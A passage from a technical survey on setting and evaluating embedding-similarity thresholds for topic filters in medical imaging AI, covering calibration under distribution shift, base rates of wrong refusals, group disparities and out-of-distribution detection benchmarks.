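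The 95% acceptance rate is exact for the sample but only an estimate for new images. Suppose the operator has 100 chest X-rays and sets the threshold to refuse five of them. For 95% of such samples, the filter will refuse between 2.2% and 11.3% of future chest X-rays. With 1,000 images, the range narrows to between 3.8% and 6.5%. Both ranges assume that the sampled images are independent of one another, unlike ten X-rays of one patient, and that they come from the same population as the future images, unlike X-rays from another hospital.

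### The same scans, converted differently

*Quality-Gated CycleGAN with Frequency-Split Composition for Structure-Constrained Contrast-Like Enhancement* (Gill, Choi and Kim, 2026) measured how far a refusal rate can shift outside the hospital where the developers set the thresholds. Its gate checks chest CT slices saved as ordinary picture files, using features such as brightness and edge sharpness instead of embeddings. Its figures therefore apply to embedding filters only by analogy, although the thresholds came from a sample of acceptable images, as in the method above.

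The gate has six rules, each of which rejects the most extreme 2.5% of the reference images in one direction, such as those with the weakest edges. A slice fails if it breaks any rule, so the gate rejects between 8.6% and 10.8% of its own reference images. If the rules were independent, the figure would be about 14%. Any filter that refuses an input for failing one of several tests will wrongly refuse more inputs than a single test would, so the operator should set the refusal rate for the combined decision.

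Gill and colleagues then ran the gate on 1,824 slices from 76 CT studies in a public collection. A CT scan records a wide range of densities, and whoever saves a slice as a picture must choose which part of that range to spread between black and white. The gate passed 84.2% of the slices with one choice, and 92.9% when the researchers converted the same scans the way their own hospital does. The conversion alone reduced the number of rejected slices from 288 to about 130. The effect was larger on 24 outside series taken without contrast dye, where the pass rate was 31.4% with the first conversion and 80.2% with the hospital's.

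Scanner settings also mattered. The gate passed 90% of the slices in three series from Siemens scanners, but only 31% in three others from the same manufacturer that had thicker slices and a slightly different reconstruction setting. Three series are too few for a reliable rate, but the difference suggests that calibrating once for each manufacturer would not be enough.

The choice of calibration patients also had a large effect. The thresholds for contrast scans came from only 11 patients. Leaving out one of them lowered the outside pass rate from 0.842 to 0.698, while leaving out any other kept it between 0.804 and 0.851. When Gill and colleagues redrew the calibration patients at random 1,000 times, the share of outside slices that the gate rejected ranged from 11.5% to 55.0%, ignoring the most extreme 5% of draws. Adding 30 more patients from their own hospital lowered the outside pass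 rate to 0.688. A larger sample from one hospital represents that hospital's images better, but it doesn't make the thresholds fit images from elsewhere.

In all 1,000 draws, the gate still caught every slice that the researchers had deliberately blurred, shrunk or heavily compressed. A developer who tested only on damaged images would have concluded that the gate worked equally well everywhere.

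Gill and colleagues advise recalibrating on a representative sample when a new site exports its images differently. An embedding filter probably needs recalibrating too, because a change in contrast alters the pixels the encoder receives and so may alter the cosine. Recalibration takes only a set of confirmed chest X-rays from the new hospital. If these score 0.03 lower, the operator has to lower the threshold by 0.03 to accept 95% of them again. Off-topic images that used to fall just short may then pass, so the operator also needs to measure wrong acceptances again.

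### When off-topic uploads are rare

Suppose users upload 10,000 images, of which 100 are off-topic, and the filter accepts 95% of the valid images and 40% of the off-topic ones. It refuses 495 valid images and 60 off-topic ones. Only 60 of its 555 refusals, or about 11%, are correct, so a user who gets a refusal has most likely uploaded a valid image. The filter is still useful because it reduces the share of off-topic images from 1% of uploads to 0.4% of what reaches the model.

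The share of correct refusals is low because valid images are so much more common. If π is the share of uploads that are off-topic, a the share of valid images that the filter accepts, and b the share of off-topic images that it accepts, then

share of refusals that are correct = π(1 − b) / [π(1 − b) + (1 − π)(1 − a)]

With the same filter, 57% of refusals are correct if a tenth of uploads are off-topic, and 1.2% are correct if one in 1,000 is. A developer who tests the filter on equal numbers of valid and off-topic images will find that 92% of its refusals are correct. To predict how a filter will behave in use, an operator therefore needs to estimate how often people upload off-topic images, as well as know how often the filter accepts valid images and off-topic ones.

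The effect of a stricter threshold depends on how the scores are distributed. The table below assumes that the scores of valid and off-topic images follow bell curves of equal width. Under this assumption, if a filter accepts 95% of valid images and 40% of off-topic ones, the two groups' average scores are 1.9 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of 91%.

| Valid images accepted | Off-topic images accepted | Valid images refused | Off-topic images refused | Correct share of refusals | Off-topic images that pass |
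|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 67% | 99 | 33 | 25% | 67 |
| 95% | 40% | 495 | 60 | 11% | 40 |
| 90% | 27% | 990 | 73 | 7% | 27 |
| 80% | 15% | 1,980 | 85 | 4% | 15 |

Each tightening of the threshold adds more wrong refusals per extra off-topic image stopped than the one before. Moving from 99% to 95% adds about 15 wrong refusals for every extra off-topic image that the filter stops, the next step about 38, and the last about 80. Of these four settings, 95% is the best choice only for an operator who would tolerate between 15 and 38 wrong refusals to stop one more off-topic image. There is no reason to expect that tolerance from the number 95 itself, which is a convention for comparing detectors, so an operator who adopts it without doing this calculation accepts an unknown trade-off.

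A second check of the refused images can recover most of the valid ones. At the 95% setting, a person would review 555 images instead of 10,000 and could restore the 495 valid ones. This check would not catch the 40 off-topic images that the filter accepted.

### How three systems chose their cutoffs

Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, has a safety filter that checks output images against a list of blocked concepts. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) describes how the filter works, based on its source code, because the developers had not documented it. After the generator makes an image, CLIP's image encoder turns it into a vector of 768 numbers. The filter computes the cosine between this vector and the stored text embedding of each of 17 concepts. Each concept has its own threshold, and the filter blacks out the image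 if any cosine is above its concept's threshold.

This filter refuses images when similarity is high, so lowering a threshold makes it stricter. If an image is close to any of three special concepts, all of which describe children, the filter automatically lowers the thresholds for all 17 concepts by 0.01. Those thresholds range only from 0.18 to 0.22, so the reduction is a quarter of the range.

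The developers gave no reason for these values. They released the concepts only as vectors, and told Rando and colleagues that they had withheld the words to limit users' exposure to explicit content. All 17 concepts turned out to concern nudity or sex, so the filter does not check for violence, and Rando and colleagues found that it misses some sexual images. Boykis (2022) describes the tuning as manual and based on human judgement, and quotes a code comment warning that a stronger setting makes the filter more likely to block harmless images. The developers evidently knew about this trade-off but published no measurement of it.

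*Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (Russo, Bombini and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers engineers' questions about European train-control specifications. The assistant first retrieves the passages closest to the question, usually three, which the language model uses to write its answer. An input filter refuses the question if its average cosine similarity to those passages is below 0.3. An output filter withholds the finished answer if its average similarity to the same passages is below 0.5. Russo and colleagues chose both cutoffs "after a testing phase", aiming to exclude most undesirable behaviour, but they report no scores or error rates from that phase.

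This score depends on the search as well as the question. Suppose the search finds one very good passage and two poor ones for a valid question, with cosines of 0.60, 0.15 and 0.10. The average is 0.28, so the assistant refuses. An off-topic question with a cosine of 0.32 to all three of its passages gets through. Using the highest cosine instead of the average would rank these two questions correctly, but it would also let a question in because of a single accidental match.

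After the first round of testing, which used 108 questions, testers reported that the refusal message sometimes appeared when it was not needed. The developers then added keyword matching to the search and rewrote the model's instructions, and testers found that the message appeared more appropriately in the second round. Better passages raise the average for a valid question, so improving the search can reduce wrong refusals even if the cutoff stays at 0.3. But Russo and colleagues made several changes at once and did not count the refusals, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

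*Grounded Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Drafting of Radiology Impressions Using Case-Based Similarity Search* (Samanta, 2026) presents a system that drafts the conclusion of a chest X-ray report from similar past cases. The system embeds the new image with a general-purpose CLIP model and finds the closest stored case. If the cosine similarity between the two is below a "predefined threshold", it refuses to draft. Samanta gives neither the threshold's value nor a reason for choosing it.

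On an internal set of chest X-rays, the system refused nothing, and the average cosine with the closest case was 0.98. That is a good result for valid inputs, but a filter that accepted everything would also achieve it. The 0.98 average is also unsurprising, because Restrepo and colleagues measured an average cosine of about 0.94 between chest X-rays in CLIP. The only off-topic check that Samanta describes used a photograph of something other than a chest, which is a much easier test than a knee X-ray would have been. The system refused the photograph at the default threshold, but drafted a report after Samanta lowered the threshold for a demonstration mode, which Samanta advises against using in a clinic.

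### Wrong refusals that fall on some people more than others

An overall refusal rate for valid inputs can hide large differences between them. Rando and colleagues generated 15 harmless images of one politician in a swimsuit, and the Stable Diffusion filter blocked eight. When they put another politician, an actress, "a man" or "a woman" in the same scene, the filter blocked none. They found that CLIP places pictures of the first politician close to the blocked concept "nsfw" ("not safe for work").

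With only 15 images, the true rate for that scene could be anywhere from 27% to 79%. Rando and colleagues found the case by chance, so we can't tell from it how many other people the filter treats this way. The case does show that an association in the encoder can cause wrong refusals that a developer would be unlikely to anticipate. Raising the "nsfw" threshold until these images pass would also let through some explicit images of other people.

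Others had similar trouble with the filter. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) left it out of an evaluation because it flagged too many harmless images. In *NSFW for chest xrays*, an undated discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user reports that the filter flagged many chest X-rays as explicit after Stable Diffusion had altered them slightly. This is one person's account, with no count of the images and no established cause. Other users advised switching the filter off. People may well do the same with a topic filter if it wrongly refuses them often enough.

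Wrong refusals can also affect some groups of people more than others. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) audited three widely used classifiers that flag explicit images. They found that the classifiers wrongly flagged harmless images of women more often than those of men, even when the women were doing ordinary things. The classifiers also wrongly flagged images of lighter-skinned people and younger people more often.

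Developers had earlier used CLIP to filter training data collected from the web, discarding pairs with a low cosine between image and caption. The cutoff for the LAION-400M collection was 0.3, while the developers of another collection, DataComp, kept the top 30% of pairs. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers chose such cutoffs to improve the test results of models trained on the remaining data, without considering who appeared in the discarded pairs.

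Hong and colleagues repeated the DataComp procedure on 12.8 million pairs and compared pass rates. In a sample of 100,000 captions, 48% of those in English passed, a higher rate than for any other common language. Captions with words for LGBTQ+ identities passed less often than captions with other identity terms. Among images with a single face, those of younger women passed more often than those of younger men, but those of older men passed more often than those of older women. The sample had 42% more images of men than of women before filtering and 64% more afterwards.

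The researchers guessed the groups in this study from keywords and face-analysis software. The filter also compared each image with its own caption, not with a permitted topic, so a low pass rate may partly reflect poor captions. The study is still relevant by analogy, because if one group's inputs tend to score lower for any reason, a single threshold will refuse that group more often. The language result is especially relevant to text filters. CLIP learned from English captions, so a filter built on it may refuse a Spanish request about a chest X-ray that it would accept in English.

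In a hospital, children might be the group with lower scores if most of the chest X-rays used to set up the filter came from adults. Suppose children account for 10% of the 9,900 valid images in the earlier example, and the filter accepts 97% of the adults' images but only 77% of the children's. The overall acceptance rate is still 95%, but the filter refuses 228 of the 990 children's images and 267 of the 8,910 adults' images, so nearly half of the wrongly refused images are children's.

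To detect this, the operator has to measure each group's refusal rate separately, which requires enough images from each. A calibration sample of 1,000 chest X-rays with the same mix contains only 100 from children, too few to measure their refusal rate precisely. If the filter can read the patient's age from the file, a lower threshold for children would reduce their wrong refusals, but it would also make it easier for a child's knee X-ray to pass. Adding children's chest X-rays to the stored examples may raise the scores of other children's chest X-rays without a change to the threshold, but the operator would have to check whether children's knee X-rays also score higher.

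## Off-topic images that pass without any attack

Moving a threshold helps only if the score ranks in-domain images above off-topic ones. Ju and colleagues tested this ranking for seven CLIP-like encoders on medical images. In one setting, ordinary photographs scored higher than real chest X-rays about 87% of the time, although nobody had altered the photographs to deceive the encoder.

### Three kinds of foreign image

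The study covers retinal images, chest X-rays and microscope images of lung tissue. Each field has 300 in-domain images from two classes, and the permitted descriptions name those two classes. Ju and colleagues then add images of another disease, images from another device or body part, and 300 photographs from ImageNet.

| Field | In-domain classes | Another disease | Another device or body part |
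|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | normal, diabetic retinopathy | glaucoma, macular degeneration | ultra-wide-field retinal images |
| Chest X-ray | normal, pneumonia | COVID-19 pneumonia | CT slices, normal and pneumonia |
| Lung tissue | benign, adenocarcinoma | squamous cell carcinoma | colon tissue, benign and adenocarcinoma |

A filter that checks only the topic should accept the X-rays showing another disease. The hospital's filter needs to stop the CT slices and the photographs.

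### The encoder that could not read the X-rays

One of the seven encoders is a general-purpose CLIP. BiomedCLIP, PMC-CLIP and UniMedCLIP were trained on many kinds of medical image, while FLAIR specialises in the retina, MedCLIP in radiology and QuiltNet in tissue. Ju and colleagues first scored all the images with maximum concept matching (MCM), the softmax score described earlier. The table gives the AUROCs for chest X-rays, in percent. The second column shows how well the encoder distinguishes normal chest X-rays from those with pneumonia, and the others show how well the score separates in-domain X-rays from foreign images.

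| Encoder | Normal or pneumonia | Another disease | CT slices | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose CLIP | 47 | 42 | 31 | 99.96 |
| BiomedCLIP | 43 | 46 | 54 | 48 |
| PMC-CLIP | 65 | 51 | 49 | 19 |
| UniMedCLIP | 91 | 63 | 77 | 70 |
| MedCLIP | 88 | 54 | 76 | 63 |

The general-purpose CLIP did no better than guessing at detecting pneumonia, yet it separated X-rays from photographs almost perfectly. On retinal images, it scored 50% on diagnosis and 99.8% on telling them apart from photographs. On lung tissue, the scores were 76% and 99.8%. Ju and colleagues suggest that CLIP saw few medical images in training, so its features separate them from everyday pictures.

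The two results are compatible because MCM measures how much better an image matches one description than the others, whether or not that description is correct. If CLIP matches every chest X-ray to "pneumonia", it is useless for diagnosis, but the X-rays will still score above photographs that match both descriptions about equally well.

UniMedCLIP classified the X-rays far more accurately but ranked photographs above them in about 30% of pairs. PMC-CLIP ranked most photographs above the X-rays. BiomedCLIP did the same with retinal images, where its AUROC for photographs was 22%. An operator who picks an encoder for its diagnostic accuracy may therefore get a filter that accepts unrelated photographs.

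### No scoring method wins everywhere

Ju and colleagues next compared eleven scoring methods, using one encoder for each field. "Max-Logits" is the maximum cosine, and the energy score and GL-MCM are variants of the scores already introduced. Three rows use hierarchical prompts, the paper's term for descriptions that ChatGPT-4o wrote at one or several levels of detail. These descriptions mention the disease, the type of image and the organ, as in "This fundus image shows microaneurysms".

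The last five methods also learn from 50 labelled in-domain images per class. CoOp and LoCoOp, for example, use them to tune the wording of the descriptions. The table gives AUROCs in percent, with "disease", "device" and "photo" standing for the three kinds of foreign image.

| Method | Retina: disease | Chest: disease | Tissue: disease | Retina: device | Chest: CT | Tissue: colon | Retina: photo | Chest: photo | Tissue: photo |
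|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Logits | 40.3 | 44.0 | 60.9 | 42.8 | 62.5 | 38.1 | 73.8 | 47.2 | 83.2 |
| Energy | 39.8 | 43.7 | 49.9 | 43.8 | 58.9 | 43.5 | 71.4 | 45.4 | 84.0 |
| GL-MCM | 52.1 | 54.5 | 50.3 | 43.5 | 66.3 | 44.5 | 74.1 | 54.2 | 55.1 |
| MCM | 53.9 | 53.7 | 55.9 | 42.4 | 75.9 | 39.8 | 76.4 | 62.9 | 51.9 |
| MCM, one level | 61.6 | 67.9 | 48.6 | 65.6 | 79.5 | 40.3 | 52.2 | 13.3 | 69.5 |
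| MCM, several levels | 66.7 | 71.1 | 63.0 | 87.7 | 82.5 | 37.5 | 82.4 | 35.1 | 59.3 |
| CoOp | 70.3 | 76.4 | 67.2 | 45.6 | 83.5 | 55.6 | 90.4 | 56.2 | 66.4 |
| LoCoOp | 72.6 | 74.5 | 55.6 | 52.3 | 71.2 | 57.2 | 92.1 | 45.7 | 63.1 |
| TipAdapter | 68.9 | 72.5 | 61.3 | 50.6 | 80.4 | 40.1 | 80.4 | 64.5 | 50.0 |
| HGCLIP | 54.5 | 68.3 | 50.4 | 43.5 | 55.4 | 48.2 | 56.5 | 50.8 | 55.7 |
| LoCoOp, several levels | 74.1 | 77.9 | 69.5 | 62.4 | 82.9 | 49.9 | 88.3 | 44.2 | 66.7 |

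Six methods each lead in at least one of the nine columns. MCM with several levels of description is the best at spotting ultra-wide-field retinal images and the worst at spotting colon tissue. LoCoOp is the best at spotting photographs in the retina tests, but does worse than guessing in the chest tests.

Even the best result for CT slices, 83.5%, would give the hospital a weak filter. If the scores follow the two bell curves assumed in the previous section, a threshold that accepts 95% of chest X-rays would also accept about 60% of the CT slices.

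### Why photographs can outrank X-rays

The lowest figure in the table is 13.3%, for photographs against chest X-rays with UniMedCLIP and one level of description, though the paper's text gives 13.1%. The encoder is also in some doubt, because the table's plain MCM figures for UniMedCLIP match those for MedCLIP in the paper's bar chart. But *CLASP* (Islam, Panambur and colleagues, 2026) found the same reversal in its own test of UniMedCLIP, where the MCM score with two descriptions had an AUROC of 27.6% for photographs against chest X-rays.

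Ju and colleagues observe that some medical encoders assign all natural photographs to a single class, which makes their predictions overconfident. As the earlier example with the dog showed, softmax ignores how well an image fits the descriptions overall. With only two descriptions, the score reduces to

S_MCM(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−|cos(v, d_1) − cos(v, d_2)| / T))

The score depends only on the difference between the two cosines, so a chest X-ray that matches "a normal chest X-ray" and "a chest X-ray showing pneumonia" almost equally well gets a low score, while a photograph that matches both poorly but unequally gets a high one.

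The diagnosis is often uncertain in real X-rays. Sadman, Zulkernine and Kwan (2025), in *Interpreting Biomedical VLMs on High-Imbalance Out-of-Distributions*, tested BiomedCLIP on a chest X-ray collection absent from its training data. Without further training, the model over-predicted all 14 labels and separated them poorly. A filter whose descriptions are disease names treats this uncertainty about the diagnosis as evidence that the image is outside the permitted domain.

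The photographs may all fall on the same side because the encoder packs them into a narrow region, as the cone effect would suggest. For vectors of length 1, the difference between the cosines is the dot product of v with d_1 − d_2. A medical encoder learns to spread medical images along the direction d_1 − d_2, but little or nothing in its training determines where photographs fall along it. If the photographs are packed closely together, the same description will lead by a similar amount for all of them. The size of that lead then depends on the descriptions.

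The wording of the descriptions has a large effect. When Islam and colleagues increased the number of descriptions from two to eight, UniMedCLIP's AUROC for photographs rose from 27.6% to 84.6%. Ju and colleagues' more detailed descriptions raised their AUROC only from 13.3% to 35.1%. An operator who rewrites the permitted descriptions should therefore test the filter on photographs again, even if the encoder and the formula stay the same.

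Reversing the score would not solve the problem. It would turn 13.3% into 86.7% for photographs, but also 79.5% into 20.5% for CT slices.

### Keeping the information that softmax discards

Photographs may get higher softmax scores than X-rays and still lie far from them in the embedding space. Das, Wasalathilaka and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *PROTON*, using Ju and colleagues' retinal test. MCM gave ultra-wide-field and standard retinal images nearly identical scores, although the two groups occupied different regions of the space. A threshold that accepted 95% of the standard images also accepted about 95% of the ultra-wide-field ones.

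PROTON therefore adds a comparison with stored images, which it collects while in use. Whenever MCM gives an image a share of at least 0.7, PROTON stores the image's vector under the best-matching class, up to 100 per class. Once each class has five vectors, it averages each class's vectors and measures how close every new image is to the nearest average. The final score combines this closeness with the MCM score, and the weight of each depends on how much recent MCM scores have varied.

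For ultra-wide-field images, the AUROC rose from 42.4% to 66.3%, and wrong acceptances at the usual setting fell from 95% to 69%. For photographs, the AUROC rose from 76.4% to 84.5%. The operator needs no labelled images, though nearest-neighbour scoring with labelled retinal images did somewhat better, reaching 70.8% on the ultra-wide-field test. In a radiology test with UniMedCLIP, PROTON raised the AUROC for images with a changed appearance from 44.7% to 90.4%.

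PROTON learns from the images with the highest MCM shares. If these are photographs, they will enter the store and make later photographs look familiar. Das and colleagues found that PROTON still outperformed MCM when only a tenth of incoming images were in-domain, although the gain was much smaller. Islam and colleagues tested a successor, PROTON+, on microscope images with BiomedCLIP. It reached only 24% on the far off-topic images, against 37% for MCM. They did not trace the cause, but off-topic images in the store would produce such a result.

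### CLASP and the distance from known images

CLASP avoids this risk by using a fixed set of images that the operator knows to be in-domain. The usual scores use only the last layer of the image encoder. CLASP compares the vectors from several layers with every permitted description and keeps all the cosines instead of only the highest. It then adds a version of the image vectors compressed to 32 numbers. The score is the Mahalanobis distance between this combined list and the lists for the known images.

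Islam and colleagues tested CLASP on chest X-rays, microscope images and brain scans. The in-domain chest X-rays came from the RSNA collection and showed normal lungs or pneumonia. The foreign images were chest X-rays with other findings, children's chest X-rays, and photographs. The table gives AUROCs with UniMedCLIP, in percent.

| Score | Other findings | Children's chest X-rays | Photographs |
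|---|---|---|---|
| MCM, two descriptions | 54.2 | 46.8 | 27.6 |
| MCM, eight descriptions | 54.2 | 78.4 | 84.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance, images only | 62.0 | 99.97 | 100 |
| CLASP, two descriptions | 66.4 | 99.91 | 100 |

The plain Mahalanobis distance between image vectors separates photographs perfectly with both UniMedCLIP and BiomedCLIP, so UniMedCLIP's trouble with photographs comes from the score rather than the encoder. In Ming and colleagues' tests on everyday objects, by contrast, MCM usually beat the Mahalanobis distance.

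At the setting where the filter based on Mahalanobis distance refuses 95% of the children's X-rays, it refuses none of the in-domain ones. This result is good only if the tool is for adults, since a hospital that treats children would want the filter to accept both. Distance from stored images measures any difference from them, including the patient's age, whether or not it matters to the operator.

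Differences between collections may also explain some of the best scores. The X-rays with other findings came from an NIH collection that overlaps with RSNA, so duplicates had to be removed. No method scored above 66% in that test. In the brain test, the healthy scans and the scans with tumours came from two separate projects, and CLASP scored 99.97%. CLASP may have detected the tumours, differences in how the projects prepared their scans, or both.

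With UniMedCLIP, MCM scored 47% on slightly off-topic microscope images, slightly worse than guessing, while the Mahalanobis distance scored 80% and CLASP 88%. Setting CLASP to catch 95% of these images would wrongly refuse 31% of valid ones. With BiomedCLIP, CLASP scored 71%, slightly below the simpler Mahalanobis distance at 73%. The test follows *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical benchmark that compared 24 detection methods and also found weaknesses on certain kinds of change.

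Choosing the right layer is difficult. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) reports that the most useful layer varies with the type of medical image, and proposes choosing layers by how concentrated the scores of in-domain images are. Islam and colleagues found only a weak link between this concentration and detection of off-topic images that resemble in-domain ones. In their chest X-ray test with two descriptions, the method reached 83% on photographs but only 20% on children's X-rays.

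### Near images outside medicine

Near images are also difficult for detectors outside medicine. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) introduces three tests because detectors were already scoring close to the maximum on older ones.

ImageNet-X splits the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 500 permitted and 500 foreign ones, placing closely related classes on opposite sides. For example, Dalmatians are permitted and Great Pyrenees are foreign. ImageNet-FS-X makes the same split but also includes drawings, damaged images and other changes in appearance on both sides. Wilds-FS-X uses pictures from wildlife cameras, divided by species, and satellite images, divided by land use or type of building.

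Nine CLIP-based methods were evaluated on every test. The table gives AUROCs in percent for MCM and the best method, along with the range across all nine. The first row is an older test whose off-topic images clearly differ from the permitted ones.

| Test | MCM | Range | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far off-topic images | 90.5 | 90.4–94.8 | NegLabel |
| ImageNet-X | 74.3 | 67.4–81.0 | NegPrompt |
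| ImageNet-FS-X | 68.8 | 62.3–75.1 | NegPrompt |
| Wildlife cameras | 76.4 | 57.6–78.7 | NegLabel |
| Satellite images | 52.8 | 51.4–56.4 | CoOp |

NegLabel, which chooses negative words far from the permitted classes, did best on images that were also far from those classes, but did worse than MCM on ImageNet-X. NegPrompt, which learns its negative descriptions, did best on ImageNet-X and worst on wildlife-camera images. MCM accepted 74% of the off-topic images in ImageNet-X, so Ming and colleagues' smaller test, in which it accepted only 5% of similar animals and objects, understated how often it can fail.

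The satellite images are perhaps the most like X-rays, because they all look alike to an untrained eye and the differences that matter are small. All nine methods performed close to chance on them. More training did not reliably help. On wildlife pictures from new camera locations, CoOp raised the share of animals that CLIP named correctly from 15% to 41%, but the AUROC for detecting foreign species fell from 76% to 71%.

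Cao and colleagues had found the same contrast with older detectors in a benchmark of chest X-rays, retinal images and tissue slides.

None of these tests of CLIP-like encoders includes a knee X-ray, the hospital's most likely mistake. An operator would have to test knee X-rays separately, because they are the same type of image as a chest X-ray, unlike CT slices, but show a different body part, unlike a child's chest X-ray.

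### One encoder or two

Ju and colleagues' results suggest a two-stage filter. The general-purpose CLIP would first remove photographs, which it separates almost perfectly. A medical encoder would then check for CT slices, which CLIP ranks above chest X-rays more often than not. This design is an inference from separate measurements, and there seems to be no published test of it.

A second stage also refuses more valid images, as the six rules in Gill and colleagues' gate did. For two independent stages to accept 95% of valid X-rays overall, each would have to accept about 97.5%, so each would let through more off-topic images than it would at 95%.

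CLASP's results weaken the case for a second encoder. Since the Mahalanobis distance separated photographs perfectly with either medical encoder, an operator with a good collection of X-rays could use one encoder for both jobs. A general-purpose CLIP is more attractive to an operator who has only written descriptions.

The evidence on far images comes almost entirely from ImageNet-style photographs. A peer reviewer of Ju and colleagues' paper objected that such photographs may not reflect what a deployed system receives, and that the study covered few fields and classes. Ju and colleagues replied that they had included the photographs mainly for completeness and consistency with earlier work, and had consulted medical experts on the other cases. An upload tool may well receive scanned letters, screenshots and drawings, but neither study reports results for these.

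### Images with mixed content

So far each image has been either permitted or foreign. A user may instead upload a screenshot with a chest X-ray next to a chat window, or a phone picture of an X-ray on a cluttered desk. CLIP summarises the whole image in one vector. Its encoder computes a vector v_r for each region r, gives it a weight a_r and adds up the results:

v = Σ_r a_r v_r

The weights add up to 1. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) point out in *GL-MCM* that this step does not account for which objects the operator permits. Permitted and foreign objects therefore dilute each other's contributions.

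Suppose regions showing a chest X-ray have a cosine of 0.30 with the permitted description and foreign regions have 0.05. If the foreign regions carry 5% of the weight, the average is 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.29. The drop of 0.01 is small compared with the ordinary variation between chest X-rays, so the filter accepts the image. If the foreign regions carry 60% of the weight, the average drops to 0.15, and the filter may refuse the image even though it contains a valid X-ray. Scaling the combined vector back to length 1 raises both figures somewhat.

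GL-MCM, which stands for global-local maximum concept matching, also scores each region separately. It calculates the softmax shares for every region and takes the highest share found anywhere:

S_local(x) = max_{r,i} exp(cos(v_r, d_i) / T) / Σ_j exp(cos(v_r, d_j) / T)

S_GL(x) = S_MCM(x) + λ S_local(x)

The operator sets λ. A small value favours images dominated by the permitted object, while a large value also admits images where that object is only a small part. Miyai and colleagues used 0.5 for ImageNet and 1 for pictures with several objects.

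One test used 5,000 everyday photographs from COCO, each containing one permitted kind of object and at least one foreign kind. The filter had to accept these and refuse images without any permitted object. GL-MCM reduced the average FPR95 from 74% to 62%. In a similar test with 1,000 images from Pascal-VOC, it fell from 39% to 31%, and on ImageNet from 43% to 35%. The extra scores raised the time per image from 19 to 32 milliseconds.

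At an FPR95 of 62%, most off-topic images still get through. The regional score alone was also much worse than MCM on ImageNet, with an average FPR95 of 74%, and it accepted 92% of a set of texture images. This version of CLIP divides an image into 196 regions, and an accidental match in just one is enough for a high score.

GL-MCM is also designed to accept mixed images. If a user uploads a chest X-ray and a knee X-ray side by side, the chest gives the image a high regional score, and the knee cannot lower it. The operator could try to refuse such images by using the lowest regional score instead of the highest, but this might also refuse nearly every valid chest X-ray, because these have regions that match nothing well, such as the black background. Cropping the image to the chest X-ray before scoring it would be more practical, though the operator would then have to make sure that the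 generative model receives only the cropped part.

Regional scores have not consistently improved results on medical encoders. In Ju and colleagues' tests, GL-MCM does worse than MCM on CT slices (66.3% against 75.9%) and on photographs for two of the three fields. In Islam and colleagues' chest X-ray test, GL-MCM raised UniMedCLIP's AUROC for photographs from 27.6% to 33.2% with two descriptions and from 84.6% to 91.5% with eight. In *Global and Local Vision-Language Alignment for Few-Shot Learning and Few-Shot OOD Detection*, Yan, Guan and colleagues combine whole-image and regional comparisons for medical images, but their method needs labelled in-domain examples. None of these medical tests was designed around mixed images.

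### From a wrong acceptance to a wrong report

The benchmarks in this section test only the filter's components and the scores they produce. None of them puts a report-drafting model behind the filter and counts how many off-topic images lead to a plausible report. The evaluation of Samanta's drafting system, described earlier, comes closest, but it included only one off-topic photograph.

The share of bad reports should be lower than the share of wrong acceptances, because some models decline unsuitable images themselves. Multiplying the filter's failure rate by the model's gives the share of bad reports only if the two failures are independent. For example, if a filter accepts 40% of off-topic images and the model, used alone, answers 14% of off-topic images, the product is 5.6%. But Ju and colleagues note that CLIP often serves as the image encoder inside multimodal language models. A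 model that shares the filter's encoder may make the same mistakes, so the images that pass the filter could be the ones the model mistakes for chest X-rays. In the worst case, the filter would accept every off-topic image that the model answers, and 14% of off-topic images would end in a report.

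## Requests that are on topic but not allowed

Even a topic filter that never accepted an off-topic image would let through some requests that the operator forbids. Xue, Abbasi-Asl and Pedarsani (2026), in *Enhancing the Safety of Medical Vision-Language Models by Synthetic Demonstrations*, give the example of a user who asks for detailed instructions for using a CT scan for insurance fraud. If the user sends this to a tool for reading CT scans, an image filter accepts the scan because it is genuine, and a text filter probably accepts the request because it is about the scan.

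Embedding similarity measures topic, not permission, and the two can combine in four ways.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| On topic | Describe the findings in this CT scan | Explain how to use this CT scan for insurance fraud |
| Off topic | Write code that sorts a list | Explain how to forge a bank statement |

A topic filter separates on-topic requests from off-topic ones, but the operator also needs to separate the on-topic requests that are allowed from those that aren't. A stricter threshold won't do this, because it refuses the requests least typical of the topic, which aren't necessarily the harmful ones.

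The operator might try to include what is allowed in the stored descriptions, for example "a question about a CT scan, but not about fraud". This can work only if a small change in wording that reverses the meaning also changes the score enough to change the filter's decision.

### Small edits and opposite meanings

Suppose a radiologist tells the report-drafting tool, "Do not leave out the nodule." Without "Do not", the instruction asks for a false report. "Be sure to mention the nodule" keeps the original meaning but changes most of the words. The Jaccard overlap measures shared wording by dividing the number of distinct words that two texts have in common by the number of distinct words that appear in either. The original instruction shares four of six words with its opposite (0.67) and two of ten with its restatement (0.20). A score that mostly tracks wording will therefore place the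 original closer to its opposite than to the restatement.

Changing a quantity from "5 mg" to "50 mg", or weakening an obligation from "must" to "should", also leaves nearly the whole sentence intact.

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) traces text encoders' trouble with negation to how they learn. They infer a word's meaning from the words around it, and a statement and its negation have nearly the same words around them. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) warns that "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" can be scored as highly similar. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about research grants gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating one sentence of the pair gave 0.98.

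### Negation in a shared image-text embedding

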